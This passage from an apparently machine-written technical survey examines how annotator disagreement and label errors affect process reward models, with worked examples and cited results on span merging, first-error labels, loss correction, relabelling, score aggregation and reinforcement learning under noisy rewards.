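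The algorithm assumes that annotators' errors are independent given the true label. Simpson and Gurevych (2018), in *A Bayesian Approach for Sequence Tagging with Crowds*, call this a strong assumption, but argue that violating it does not usually change the most probable label. The most probable label can change when most annotators share a false belief. If Ben and Cara both think the Danube flows through Prague and share many similar misconceptions, the algorithm may treat their answers as true and count Ana's correct marks as false alarms.

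### Merging spans

Merging is harder when annotators choose the spans. In the earlier Danube example, Ana marked "Lake Geneva" and Ben marked "passes through Lake Geneva near Ulm". Suppose Cara, who believes the river crosses the lake somewhere else, marks "near Ulm".

| Rule | Words labelled as an error | Effect on the training target |
|---|---|---|
| Union | "passes through Lake Geneva near Ulm" | Includes words that only Ben marked |
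| Intersection | none | Becomes "no error", although all three found one |
| Token-by-token majority vote | "Lake Geneva near Ulm" | A span that nobody marked |
| Soft token labels | 1/3 on "passes through", 2/3 on "Lake Geneva near Ulm" | Keeps the shares but not the original spans |

If Ben had marked nothing, no word would have more than one vote, and the majority label would be "no error", even though two of the three annotators had marked an error. Voting first on whether the sentence contains an error, and then on where it is, would avoid this.

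*To Aggregate or Not to Aggregate. That is the Question* (Kurniawan, Mistica and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which voting produces a span that neither annotator marked. One annotator marks "my complaint against my boss" and the other marks "complaint against my boss months ago", so the vote keeps only the words they share, "complaint against my boss". The paper's own data consist of descriptions of legal problems, each highlighted by about five lawyers. Even when only the lawyer closest to the voted spans was counted for each text, F1 was only 73 for exact spans, compared with 94 for individual words.

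The same kind of fragment appears in the black sheep example from Mickus and colleagues. The union of the three annotations covers the whole answer, and the majority vote covers about three-quarters of it. The intersection covers less than half and is split into four pieces, one of which matches no annotator's span.

Simpson and Gurevych compared ways of merging spans that crowdworkers had marked as arguments. Against expert labels, token-by-token voting had an exact-match F1 of 34.8, while the best single worker had 60.0. Dawid and Skene's algorithm, applied to each token separately, reached 47.4. Simpson and Gurevych then let each worker's error rates depend on the label that worker gave the previous token, so the model could learn which workers tend to mark too much or split spans. This method reached 60.1, about the same as the best worker, without requiring that worker to be identified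 in advance. It found 39 spans exactly, compared with 17 for voting, but also produced 20 false spans instead of 4.

Another approach is to choose the whole annotation that is closest to the others, which guarantees that a person marked the result. *A General Model for Aggregating Annotations* (2023) develops methods based on distances between annotations. In the Danube example, Ben's span would be chosen because it overlaps with both of the others.

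The evidence that merging spans helps a model learn is less clear. Kurniawan and colleagues trained one model on voted spans and another on every lawyer's spans, unmerged. With BERT, an older language model, voting raised exact-span F1 from 11.8 to 18.2. With the newer DeBERTaV3, voting raised it only from 18.2 to 19.0, and word-level F1 was slightly higher without voting. Test data don't need a merged label. Huang and colleagues also scored their systems against whichever single annotator each answer matched best.

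Projects should therefore keep the individual labels. *A Corpus with Multi-Level Annotations of Patients, Interventions and Outcomes* (2018), a collection of medical abstracts, provides each worker's spans as well as a merged version, so other researchers can merge the spans differently.

### Merging first-error positions

Averaging first-error labels can give a meaningless result. If one annotator puts the first error at step 2 and another puts it at step 6, the mean and median are both step 4, which neither chose. Training on that label would teach the PRM that step 2 is right, though the first annotator marked it wrong, and that step 4 is wrong, though the second annotator judged it right.

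With an odd number of annotators, the median is always a position that someone chose, but it may have only one supporter. Suppose three annotators judge an eight-step solution and answer "step 2", "step 5" and "no error". If every step from the first error onwards counts as wrong, a majority vote on each step labels steps 1 to 4 right and steps 5 to 8 wrong. This puts the first error at step 5, the median, which only one annotator chose.

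Choosing the most common answer has a different flaw. If three of five annotators find an error but place it at steps 2, 3 and 4 respectively, and the other two choose "no error", then "no error" wins. As with spans, a project can count votes first on whether there is an error and then on its position.

Soft labels avoid choosing a single position. In the eight-step example, all three annotators call step 1 right and two of three call step 2 right, so the targets are 1 and 2/3. The annotator who stopped at step 2 doesn't judge later steps, so the other two determine the targets for steps 3 to 5, which are 1, 1 and 1/2. The one remaining annotator calls the rest right, so those targets are 1. The product of all the targets is 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3, the share of annotators who found no error. To give each annotator equal influence, the loss should weight each step by the number of people who judged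 it.

### More items or more annotators per item

Each extra judgment of the same solution takes time that an annotator could have spent on a new one. Chen, Yu and Bowman (2021), in *Clean or Annotate*, compared ways of allocating 12,000 labels. In one version, they labelled 12,000 items once. In another, they labelled 4,000 items three times and took a majority vote. In a third, they labelled 10,000 items once, trained a model on them, and collected two more labels for each of the 1,000 items whose labels the model found hardest to fit. The table gives average scores across two or three models.

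| Task | 12,000 items labelled once | 4,000 items, vote of three | 10,000 items, 1,000 relabelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive language | 81.5 | 80.4 | 81.6 |
| Whether one text implies another | 58.7 | 56.9 | 59.1 |
| Sentiment | 61.3 | 59.8 | 62.0 |
| Marking the answer in an article | 28.6 | 26.9 | 29.2 |

Labelling more items once each beat voting for every model on every task. The differences were small, and on the last task scores varied by about 4.5 points between runs. Relabelling selected items was as good or slightly better, but it may miss mistakes that most annotators share, because the model can learn to predict the wrong label.

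The best number of labels per item depends partly on how accurate annotators are. Khetan and colleagues prove that, with their training method and a large enough dataset, one label per item is best if annotators are right at least 82.5% of the time. The proof assumes two equally common classes. In their experiments, single labels were best even at much lower accuracy. With Dawid and Skene's original algorithm, however, results improved as the number of labels per item rose from one to five.

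Annotators may fall below that threshold on hard reasoning. Two ProcessBench experts gave the same answer 50% to 64% of the time, so if they erred independently, each was right at most about 71% to 80% of the time. The theorem does not apply to first-error labels, which have many possible values, but these figures are a reason to test single labelling before relying on it.

Sheng and colleagues also consider the cost of obtaining each item. When that cost is high, labelling the same item again becomes more attractive. Language models can write new solutions cheaply, but an expert can take hours to check one, which favours labelling more solutions. This advantage may shrink as a project grows, since *Drawing the Same Bounding Box Twice?* (2023), a study of objects marked in images, found that the split between new items and repeat labels mattered mainly when the budget was small.

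The total number of annotators matters, as well as the number who label each item. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025) shows mathematically that, with a fixed group of annotators, a reward model retains some error however many examples each of them labels. A project can reduce this error by hiring more annotators, even if no two of them judge the same solution, but it needs some overlap to measure reliability.

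Test data usually need more judgments per item than training data, because a wrong test label directly distorts the measurement. Estimates of how many are needed can be too low if they ignore each rater's habits. In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026), accounting for how the same raters behave across items raised the best number of raters per item from 40 to 100 on one dataset and from 9 to 20 on another.

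## What label errors do to a learned reward model

A reward model trains on the labels that annotators recorded, whether or not they are correct. The harm from errors depends on how many there are and whether they follow a pattern. Agreement figures give a rough idea of the number but very little information about the pattern.

### From agreement to an error rate

Suppose two annotators label each step right or wrong, and each mislabels a share $e$ of the steps, independently of the other. They disagree when exactly one of them is mistaken, so the share of steps on which they disagree is

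$$D = 2e(1-e), \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad e = \frac{1-\sqrt{1-2D}}{2}$$

In the study by Wu and colleagues, workers agreed on 83% of sub-sentences when judging relevance and on 92% of sentences when judging facts. Under the formula, these agreement rates correspond to error rates of about 9% and 4%.

Both rates are minimum estimates, because the formula assumes that every unit is equally easy to misjudge. If mistakes are concentrated on hard units, two annotators will more often make the same mistake, and the formula counts that as correct agreement. Mistakes that every annotator makes have no effect on $D$. Beigman Klebanov and Beigman's *From Annotator Agreement to Noise Models* models annotators as always agreeing on easy items and choosing at random on hard ones. If a fifth of the steps are hard and annotators choose between two labels with equal probability on those steps, they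 disagree on 10% of all steps. The formula then gives an error rate of 5.3%, but if the hard steps have right answers, each annotator is wrong on 10% of all steps.

The formula also assumes that annotators miss errors as often as they raise false alarms. In the evaluation by Uesato and colleagues, both raters flagged 4.8% of the majority-vote solutions, and at least one flagged 18.0%. If the raters never flag an error-free solution, these figures imply that 27% of solutions contain an error and that each rater catches 42% of them. If the raters instead never miss an error, only 4% of solutions contain one, and each rater wrongly flags 7% of the error-free solutions. Agreement data cannot distinguish the two cases, although each rater mislabels 16% of solutions in the first and 7% in the second.

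### Random flips

Let $p$ be the true probability that a step is right, given its text, and suppose that a share $\eta$ of labels flip at random. The recorded label is "right" if the step is right and the label did not flip, or if the step is wrong and the label did:

$$p(1-\eta) + (1-p)\,\eta = (1-2\eta)\,p + \eta$$

The PRM's loss is lowest when its score equals this probability, so with enough data it learns the expression on the right instead of $p$. At a flip rate of 10%, a step that is certainly right gets a score of 0.90 and a step that is certainly wrong gets 0.10. The scores move towards 0.5 but keep their order as long as fewer than half the labels flip.

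The ranking of whole solutions is less secure, because it depends on how the developer combines the step scores. Taking the mean or the lowest score preserves the ranking, but multiplying them can change it. Consider a solution with three steps that are each right with probability 0.95 and another with ten steps at 0.99. The products are 0.86 and 0.90, so the longer solution ranks higher. At a flip rate of 10%, the step scores become 0.86 and 0.892, the products fall to 0.64 and 0.32, and the shorter solution ranks higher.

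Random flips also increase the number of labels a project needs. A flip rate of $\eta$ multiplies the gap between any two steps' scores by $1-2\eta$, and the number of labels needed to detect a gap grows at least with the inverse square of its size. A project therefore needs about 1.6 times as many labels at a flip rate of 10% and more than six times as many at 30%.

Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models*, calculate how flipped labels affect individual training updates in a simplified model that already has the best possible parameters. For a step that is right with probability $q$, the average squared size of the update is proportional to $q(1-q)$ with clean labels and to $(1-4\eta)\,q(1-q)+\eta$ when labels are flipped at rate $\eta$. The two are equal when $q$ is 0.5. For an easy step with $q$ at 0.98, a flip rate of 10% makes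 the average almost six times as large. Noisy labels therefore cause easy steps to keep changing a trained model when they should barely affect it.

### Unequal rates and errors that depend on the text

Annotators may miss many errors and raise few false alarms. If $m$ is the share of wrong steps that they pass and $f$ is the share of right steps that they reject, the PRM learns

$$p(1-f) + (1-p)\,m = (1-f-m)\,p + m$$

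| True probability that the step is right | 10% of labels flip | 30% of labels flip | 60% of errors missed, 2% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.79 |
| 0.9 | 0.82 | 0.66 | 0.94 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.98 |

The order stays the same here too, as long as $f$ and $m$ add up to less than 1. *Weakly Supervised AUC Optimization* (2023) proves a similar result for training on AUC, the probability that a model scores a random positive example above a random negative one. But the scores can no longer be read as the probability that a step is correct. In the last column, even a step that is certainly wrong scores 0.60, so a developer who flags steps below 0.5 would flag nothing.

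All of this assumes that $m$ and $f$ are the same for every step. *Beyond Images* (2022) notes that most research on label noise makes this assumption. In real annotation, $m$ and $f$ depend on the text, so a wrong step can score higher than a correct one. Suppose 60% of annotators miss a subtle error, and 50% reject a correct step because it uses an unfamiliar method. The PRM learns a score of 0.60 for the wrong step and 0.50 for the correct one. More labels from the same annotators would only make these scores more precise, and a majority vote would widen the gap.

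Some kinds of text-dependent noise do less damage. *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (2016) shows that if false positives and false negatives are equally likely on any given item, a classifier can still learn the correct yes-or-no verdicts. But its scores can rank steps in the wrong order. A step with $p$ = 0.9 and a flip rate of 40% gets a score of 0.58, lower than the 0.68 for a step with $p$ = 0.7 and a flip rate of 5%, even though both scores are on the correct side of 0.5.

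Label errors do preserve the order if the noise is boundary-consistent, a condition that *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting* (2022) uses in a study of medical data. Roughly, this means that mistakes become more common as cases get closer to the borderline. That is plausible for relevance judgments, where annotators hesitate over borderline sentences. It is less plausible for reasoning, where most annotators pass a step with a hidden error even though the step is definitely wrong.

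### Misplaced first-error labels

One misplaced first-error label can corrupt several training targets. The table shows this for an eight-step solution whose first error is at step 5.

| Annotator's first error | If labelling stops at the first error | If every later step counts as wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Step 7 (two late) | Steps 5 and 6 count as right; step 7 gets a label it should not have | Steps 5 and 6 count as right |
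| Step 3 (two early) | Step 3 counts as wrong; steps 4 and 5 lose their labels | Steps 3 and 4 count as wrong |
| None | Steps 5 to 8 count as right | Steps 5 to 8 count as right |

If an annotator marks the first error $k$ steps late, the error and any steps that build on it before the mark, $k$ steps in all, are labelled as right under either rule. This trains the PRM to approve the mistake. If the annotator marks the error $k$ steps early and every later step counts as wrong, $k$ good steps are labelled as wrong. If labelling instead stops at the first error, an early mark labels only one good step as wrong, but the next $k$ steps, ending with the true error, get no label. The PRM is then trained to reject a good step and gets no information about the mistake.

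When annotators mark the first error too early, a low overall rate of incorrect step labels can hide a much higher rate among the steps labelled "wrong". Suppose 100 solutions all have their first error at step 5, and annotators mark it at step 4 in 30 of them. If labelling stops at the first marked error, the dataset has 470 step labels, of which 30, about 6%, are incorrect. But each solution has just one "wrong" label, so 30% of the steps the PRM learns to treat as errors are actually correct.

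*SCAN* (Ding, Shi et al., 2025) compared automatic first-error labels with the expert labels in ProcessBench. On problems that the labelling model usually solved, most misplaced labels were close to the true error, and more came after it than before it. A language model that continues from a faulty step can repair it and still reach the right answer, which makes the step look sound. Human labels don't depend on such continuations, so they may not share this tendency to fall after the true error.

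### Why the pattern matters more than the coefficient

In *Reliability Measurement without Limits* (2008), Reidsma and Carletta used a simulation to test whether a kappa of 0.8 makes data safe to train on. They generated 3,000 items with known labels in five categories, then corrupted the labels to imitate human coders with kappas from 0 to 1. They trained a small neural network on 2,000 of the corrupted items and tested it on the remaining 1,000 twice, once against the corrupted labels, as a real project would have to, and once against the true ones.

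Random mistakes by the simulated coders had little effect on the network, even at very low kappas. Its accuracy was higher against the true labels than against the corrupted ones, because it was often right where the test label was wrong. A project that tested its model on corrupted labels like these would therefore underestimate the model's accuracy.

The opposite happened when the coders overused one category. The network learned to overuse it too, and when kappa was low enough, its accuracy against the corrupted labels was higher than its real accuracy. This inflation began at higher kappas when the item's features predicted its true label less strongly. With a very strong relationship, it began below a kappa of about 0.55. With moderate and strong relationships, it appeared at kappas that researchers commonly tolerate, and with a weak one it could appear even above 0.8.

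A cut-off of 0.8 can therefore reject data whose random errors a model would average out and accept data whose errors the model will copy. The second failure is harder to notice in a reward model. If annotators tend to pass steps written in a confident tone, the PRM will learn to do the same, and its errors will match the test labels from the same annotators.

Beigman Klebanov and Beigman reach a similar conclusion from their model of easy and hard items. When the two categories are equally common, kappa estimates the share of items that are easy, so a kappa of 0.8 means that a fifth of the data is hard. If two annotators agree on 900 of 1,000 items, about 100 of those agreements would be due to chance. At 95% confidence, chance could account for as much as 13.8% of the agreements. To keep that figure below 5%, the annotators could disagree on at most 33 items, which corresponds to a kappa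 of 0.93.

With five annotators, a much lower kappa can still yield a clean subset. If all five agree on 660 of the 1,000 items, kappa is probably about 0.64, but at most 5% of the unanimous items are ones they labeled by guessing, because five random guesses between two labels seldom all match. This holds only if the annotators' mistakes are independent.

Beigman Klebanov and Beigman also argue that hard items tend to cluster, because certain combinations of features make an item hard. If the labels in such a cluster are random guesses, they can lead a model to misjudge easy items that resemble it, an error they call hard case bias. They cite an earlier finding that a classifier trained on one annotator's labels agreed much better with that annotator's other labels than with a colleague's. If the annotators had differed only by random mistakes, the classifier could not have learned anything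 specific to one of them.

Coin-toss labels also make it harder to compare models. If 125 of 900 test items are coin tosses, two models that are equally good on the easy items could by chance differ by as many as 35 correct answers (3.9% of the test set). This is a cautious bound. A normal approximation puts the range at about 16 answers, so improvements smaller than that may be due to chance.

Reidsma and Carletta suggest looking for patterns by taking only the disputed items and testing whether one annotator's label predicts the other's. If it does, the disagreement contains a pattern a model could learn. The test could work for error types or for labels such as "positive", "neutral" and "negative", but not for right-or-wrong labels, because on a disputed step the second label is always the opposite of the first. A project with right-or-wrong labels could instead check whether one annotator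 supplies most of the "wrong" verdicts, or train a classifier to predict from the text which steps people will dispute. If the classifier succeeds, the disagreement is not random.

### Experiments with simulated and real errors

In *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) flipped step labels in PRM800K, varying the share of solutions they corrupted and the probability of flipping each label within them. They trained PRMs with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters on these labels and tested how well each could tell whether solutions to grade-school problems reached the right answer. Discriminative PRMs, which output only a score for each step, were highly sensitive to the flips. Generative PRMs, which write out a check of each step before giving a verdict, were more robust.

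Random flips should preserve the order of step scores, yet the discriminative PRMs were sensitive to them. One likely cause is the test, in which a solution passed only if its lowest step score was above 0.5. At a flip rate of 30%, a perfectly sound step should score only 0.70, so a modest scoring error on any one step can fail the whole solution. A PRM could do badly on this test and still rank solutions fairly well.

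The training loss may also have magnified the noise, because it ignores every step after the first one labelled "wrong". If each label flips with a probability of 10%, a solution with eight correct steps has a 57% chance of at least one false "wrong" label. If Lee and colleagues flipped the labels before applying this cutoff, the PRM would not have trained on any label after the first false one. A person who looks for the first error makes one decision about the whole solution and would not produce false "wrong" labels at this rate, so the experiment may exaggerate the harm from ordinary labelling mistakes.

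The generative PRMs may be robust partly because of how Lee and colleagues prepared their training data. A language model wrote the checks, and the researchers kept only those whose verdicts matched the labels. If they applied this filter after flipping the labels, it would have removed many of the corrupted examples, because the language model would rarely make the same random mistake. It would not remove errors that the annotator and the language model both make. Lee and colleagues offer a different explanation, citing reports that random label noise can reduce overfitting in language models. They recommend outcome reward models when step labels are very noisy.

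Real errors can do more harm than simulated ones. *NOISEBENCH* (Merdjanovska, Aynetdinov and Akbik, 2024) collected several sets of labels marking the names of people, organisations, places and other entities in the same 5,885 news sentences. The researchers trained the same model on each set and tested it on carefully corrected labels. They also simulated each set by adding random mistakes to the corrected labels, matching how often each type of name was confused with each other type.

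| Source of the training labels | Real errors: share of noise | Real errors: test F1 | Simulated errors: share of noise | Simulated errors: test F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected labels | 0% | 94.0 | | |
| Experts | 5.5% | 89.8 | 5.9% | 93.7 |
| Crowdworkers, using the correct label if anyone gave it | 15.3% | 86.7 | 17.9% | 88.9 |
| Crowdworkers, majority vote | 36.6% | 70.5 | 41.3% | 72.4 |

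The contrast between real and simulated errors is clearest in the experts' labels, which had the fewest errors. The experts' mistakes lowered F1 by about 4 points, while a slightly larger number of simulated mistakes lowered it by 0.3. The simulation copied the experts' confusions between types, so the main remaining difference was which words the mistakes fell on. Simulated mistakes fell on arbitrary words, whereas real annotators might label "Swiss" as a place, a habit that a model can learn and repeat. Three further sets came from automatic methods, and for one of them the simulated errors lowered F1 more than the real ones. Across all six sets, real errors lowered F1 by an average of 2.5 points more than simulated errors.

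Merdjanovska and colleagues then trained for 100 passes through the data to see when the model memorised the errors. It fitted real errors from the beginning. With simulated errors, it at first matched the corrected labels better than the noisy training labels, and fitted the errors only later. Early stopping, a common defence against label noise, raised average F1 only from 77.2 to 77.8, even when the researchers used the corrected test labels to choose the best stopping point.

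Names in news articles are much simpler than reasoning steps, so the sizes of these effects may not carry over. The comparison still suggests that experiments with randomly flipped labels, including those by Lee and colleagues, are a poor guide to the effects of human errors.

### Correcting the loss

Developers who know their annotators' error rates can build them into the loss. The PRM still outputs $p$, but the training software converts it to $(1-f-m)\,p+m$ before comparing it with the recorded label. The loss is then lowest when $p$ is the true probability. Developers could estimate the rates from planted questions with known answers. *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks* (2020) describes another method that uses anchor points, which are examples that certainly belong to one class.

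This correction restores the scale of the scores, so a threshold of 0.5 has its intended meaning again. But if it uses the same two rates for every step, it adjusts all scores by the same rule and can't correct their order. In the earlier example, the subtle error would still score higher than the correct but unfamiliar step. Fixing that would require separate rates for different kinds of text, so the project would already need to know a lot about where its annotators make mistakes.

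*Principled Evaluation with Human Labels* (2021) points out that such methods treat disagreement as noise around one true label. It also describes an alternative in which a shared model predicts each annotator's label separately. In the work it cites, this did at least as well as training on majority votes, and the model's uncertainty tracked disagreement between annotators. For factual errors, though, a project would still have to decide whose predicted label to use as the reward.

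### Filtering and relabelling

Merdjanovska and colleagues tested six methods that filter out suspicious labels, give them less weight, replace them or delay the model's memorising of them. The table shows the results for human labels and two upper limits that require knowing the correct labels.

| Source of the training labels | No remedy | Best of six methods | Every sentence with an error removed | Every error corrected |
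|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 89.8 | 90.0 | 90.3 | 94.0 |
| Crowdworkers, using the correct label if anyone gave it | 86.7 | 88.5 | 91.8 | 94.0 |
| Crowdworkers, majority vote | 70.5 | 74.1 | 86.0 | 94.0 |

The gains are small, and a different method was best in each row. The method that helped most in the second row lowered F1 to 68.4 in the third. A project without a clean test set could not tell which to choose. On the experts' labels, even a perfect filter would have gained only half a point, while correcting the same errors gained four. The sentences that experts get wrong are probably difficult ones the model needs to learn from, so removing them loses almost as much as it gains.

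Recent work on PRMs reports larger gains, but on automatic labels, which contain more errors than human labels and different kinds of errors. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* starts from labels that count a step as right if any of eight attempts to continue from it reaches the right answer. A language model then identifies attempts that succeeded only by repairing the step, and these no longer count in the step's favour. In a second stage, a PRM trains on the corrected labels and replaces any label that differs from its score by more than a threshold. This happens three times, with the threshold falling from 0.3 to 0.1.

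| Training labels | ProcessBench F1 | Correct answers when the PRM picks one of eight |
|---|---|---|
| Original automatic labels | 30.4 | 71.5% |
| After removing repaired steps | 44.3 | 74.7% |
| After relabelling as well | 57.4 | 75.9% |

ProcessBench F1 combines how often a model finds the exact first error with how often it recognises a sound solution. Removing the repaired steps raised this score by almost 14 points, but in a separate check against human labels, it raised the accuracy of the automatic labels only from 66.5% to 69.3%. The correction targeted one systematic mistake, so these results fit the argument that the pattern of label errors matters more than their number.

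The gains in choosing answers are less impressive when compared with simple baselines. Using the PRM trained on the original labels gave worse results than taking a single answer from the language model, which was right 72.7% of the time. The final PRM only matched a majority vote over the eight answers, which got 75.8% right without a reward model.

Relabelling is also riskier when annotators tend to miss the same errors. Suppose 60% of them miss a subtle kind of error, so the PRM learns to score steps with that error at 0.6. The correct labels for these steps are 0 and the mistaken ones are 1. Both differ from 0.6 by more than 0.3, so the method replaces both with 0.6. This erases the correct labels, which were the only evidence that the steps were wrong.

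A gentler approach is to soften only the labels most likely to be wrong. Ding and colleagues keep the marked first error but give the two steps before it soft labels, based on how often attempts to complete the solution from each step succeed. If the error was marked late, the true first error is probably one of those two steps. Without any correction, their PRM quickly overfitted to the noise. Softening every label in the solution also added noise, and softening only the two steps before the marked error worked best. With human labels, a project could base the soft labels on the share of annotators who judged each step correct.

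Choosing which solutions to train on can also help. Li and colleagues ranked 565,000 automatically labelled solutions to problems involving images, giving priority to those that contained both right and wrong steps and whose "right" labels were reliable, meaning that many of the 16 attempts to continue from those steps succeeded. Training on the best 10% by this standard matched training on everything. Choosing the solutions with the lowest success rates gave the PRM slightly more wrong steps to learn from but worked less well, because many of their "right" labels were doubtful.

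Carefully correcting a small set of labels may help a project more than using a more elaborate training method. Merdjanovska and colleagues also trained on the noisy labels first and then on a small set of corrected ones. With the crowdworkers' majority labels, this raised F1 from 70.5 to 81.7, compared with 74.1 for the best of the six methods. With the experts' labels, F1 rose only from 89.8 to 90.0.

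## What reward-model errors do to selection and training

To choose between whole solutions, a developer has to combine the PRM's step scores, and the method used to combine them determines how much a wrong score can distort the choice.

### Combining the step scores

Developers can score a whole solution with the product, minimum or mean of its step scores, or with the last step's score alone. The product estimates the probability that the whole solution is right, provided that each score is the probability that a step is right if all earlier steps are. The last step's score can represent the whole solution if the PRM has learned to give low scores to every step after an error.

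The table applies these rules to three invented solutions.

| Solution | Step scores | Product | Minimum | Mean | Last step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound, with one false alarm | 0.95, 0.95, 0.30, 0.95, 0.95 | 0.24 | 0.30 | 0.82 | 0.95 |
| Wrong from step 3 on | 0.95, 0.95, 0.30, 0.30, 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.30 | 0.56 | 0.30 |
| Wrong, but the PRM misses the error | 0.80 for every step | 0.33 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

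The mean and the last step pick the sound solution, while the product and the minimum pick the one with the missed error. But if the 0.30 in the first row reflected a real mistake, the mean and the last step would choose badly instead.

Lee and colleagues compared all four rules and found only marginal differences, with the minimum slightly ahead overall. The choice of rule matters much more in reinforcement learning.

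### How false alarms accumulate

Suppose a developer rejects any solution in which the PRM flags a step, and the PRM wrongly flags 5% of correct steps, with errors independent across steps. A flawless solution with $T$ steps then passes with probability $0.95^T$. This is 0.77 for 5 steps, 0.60 for 10 and 0.13 for 40. To pass 90% of flawless 40-step solutions, the PRM could wrongly flag at most about 0.26% of correct steps.

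The problem is worst when long solutions are compared with short ones. If the PRM catches 80% of real errors and wrongly flags 5% of correct steps, a five-step solution with one error passes 16% of the time (0.2 × 0.95⁴), while a flawless 40-step solution passes 13% of the time (0.95⁴⁰). At any given length, a flawless solution is 4.75 times as likely to pass as one with a single error, although long solutions of either kind rarely pass. Best-of-N selection ranks solutions instead of passing or failing them, but ranking by the product or minimum of the step scores still favours short solutions.

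False alarms are unlikely to be fully independent. If a PRM rejects every step that uses an unfamiliar method, solutions that use the method will nearly always fail, and others will pass more often than the formula predicts. Averaging the step scores prevents false alarms from accumulating, but one wrong step in a 40-step solution then lowers the solution's score by at most 0.025.

Using fewer steps leaves fewer chances for a false alarm. In *STEPWISER*, Xiong, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to divide its reasoning into fewer, more complete steps than splitting at blank lines produces. They also ran their step judge while the model was still writing, so that it could discard a rejected step and try again. A false alarm then leads to one extra attempt instead of the loss of the whole solution.

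### Length in theory and in tests

Lee and colleagues prove a more general result about length. Let $u_t$ be the true probability that step $t$ is right if all earlier steps are, and $\hat u_t$ the PRM's estimate of it. If the developer multiplies the scores, the error in the logarithm of the result is a sum over steps:

$$\Delta = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(\log \hat u_t - \log u_t\right), \qquad \mathbb{E}[\Delta^2] \ge (\sigma^2 - 2k\rho)\,T$$

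The lower bound on the right rests on these assumptions:

- The variance of the per-step errors averages at least $\sigma^2$.
- Errors more than $k$ steps apart are uncorrelated.
- Closer errors may partly cancel, but their covariance is never below $-\rho$.
- $\sigma^2$ is larger than $2k\rho$, so the cancellation is incomplete.
- A solution whose final step is right has no earlier errors.

Under these assumptions, the expected squared error grows at least in proportion to the number of steps. With $\sigma^2$ = 0.04, $k$ = 1 and $\rho$ = 0.01, the lower bound is 0.1 for 5 steps and 0.8 for 40. The typical error in the product is at least a factor of about 1.4 for the 5-step solution and 2.4 for the 40-step one.

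For an ORM, the expected squared log-error is at most $\tau^2 + \beta^2$, where $\tau^2$ bounds the variance of its error and $\beta^2$ is its average squared bias. Neither term contains $T$, but this is largely an assumption. An ORM may well judge 40 steps less accurately than 5, so its error could grow with length too. The theorems also do not show which model is more accurate at any given length.

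The assumption about the final step excludes solutions that recover from an error. Lee and colleagues found that 15.3% of ProcessBench solutions contained a wrong step but reached the right answer. PRMs were particularly poor at recognising that these answers were right. Larger PRMs did worse than smaller ones, while larger ORMs did better. Lee and colleagues attribute this to training that stops at the first error, which teaches a PRM that nothing after an error can be right.

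Whether this is a fault depends on what the developer wants to reward. Some of these solutions corrected their mistakes, but others may have reached the right answer by luck, and a PRM meant to reward sound reasoning should reject those. The ORMs used the earlier steps as well as the final answer. Their performance dropped sharply when the researchers replaced the earlier steps with steps from other solutions.

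Lee and colleagues also tested the effect of solution length on multiple-choice questions in 14 subjects. As solutions got longer, PRMs became less accurate relative to ORMs. The table shows the correlation, across subjects, between the average number of steps and each reward model's improvement over majority voting.

| | ORM | PRM |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only scores | 0.316 | −0.058 |
| Writes out a check first | 0.399 | −0.608 |

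Only the correlation of −0.608 is significant at the 5% level, because with 14 subjects a correlation must be larger than about 0.53 in either direction. That PRM also had few long solutions to learn from, because the researchers discarded written checks that did not match the step labels, and mismatches were more common in long solutions. A language model, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, produced the step labels, so the results are not evidence about human labels alone and may reflect the model's labelling errors as well as the effect of length.

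### Why a pattern in the errors matters more under optimisation

In best-of-N selection, random scoring errors make the winner look better than it is, since a solution can win through a lucky score. Selection still beats picking at random if the scores favour good solutions on average. A systematic error can make selection worse as N grows. Suppose 1% of a model's outputs contain a persuasive mistake that the PRM scores above any correct solution. The chance that the sample includes such an output, which then wins, is 8% for N = 8, 63% for N = 100 and almost 100% for N = 1,000.

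Reinforcement learning averages over many outputs, so random errors partly cancel. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analyse this for group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common algorithm that compares several outputs to the same prompt and makes those with above-average rewards more likely. Let $p$ be the probability that the model writes a wrong solution. In their simplest case,

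$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma(p)}\,p^2(1-p)^2$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\sigma(p)$ is the standard deviation of the rewards. $J$ is the share of right solutions that get a reward minus the share of wrong solutions that get one. If $J$ is positive, $p$ falls towards zero, however noisy the rewards are. If $J$ is zero, training has no average effect, and if $J$ is negative, wrong solutions take over.

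Noise therefore slows training without changing where it ends. Rad and colleagues estimate that training takes roughly twice as long when $J$ is 0.5. Their formulas imply a larger delay late in training if some correct solutions go unrewarded. In that case, reducing a small remaining share of wrong solutions to a tenth of its size multiplies the total number of training steps by about ten, compared with about three when rewards are perfect. The researchers also trained a small model to write Python programs with artificially flipped rewards, and its accuracy rose when $J$ was positive and fell when $J$ was negative.

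This analysis treats all wrong solutions as equally likely to receive a reward, which fails when the reward model usually rewards a particular kind of error. Suppose 40% of outputs are right and get a reward 90% of the time, 55% contain ordinary errors and get one 10% of the time, and 5% contain a subtle error and get one 98% of the time. Overall, 17% of wrong solutions receive a reward, so $J$ is high, at 0.73. Training first removes the ordinary errors. The remaining wrong solutions are rewarded more often than the right ones, so $J$ falls to −0.08 and the subtle error becomes more common. An error rate measured before training would not reveal this problem.

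### Reinforcement learning with wrong answer keys

In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) tested errors that stay the same throughout training. They replaced answers to mathematics problems with wrong answers that the language model itself had produced. Accuracy fell by 1.5% when 10% of the answers were wrong and by 9.8% when all of them were. Earlier researchers had reported much less harm, but at least 16% of the answers in their supposedly wrong data were correct.

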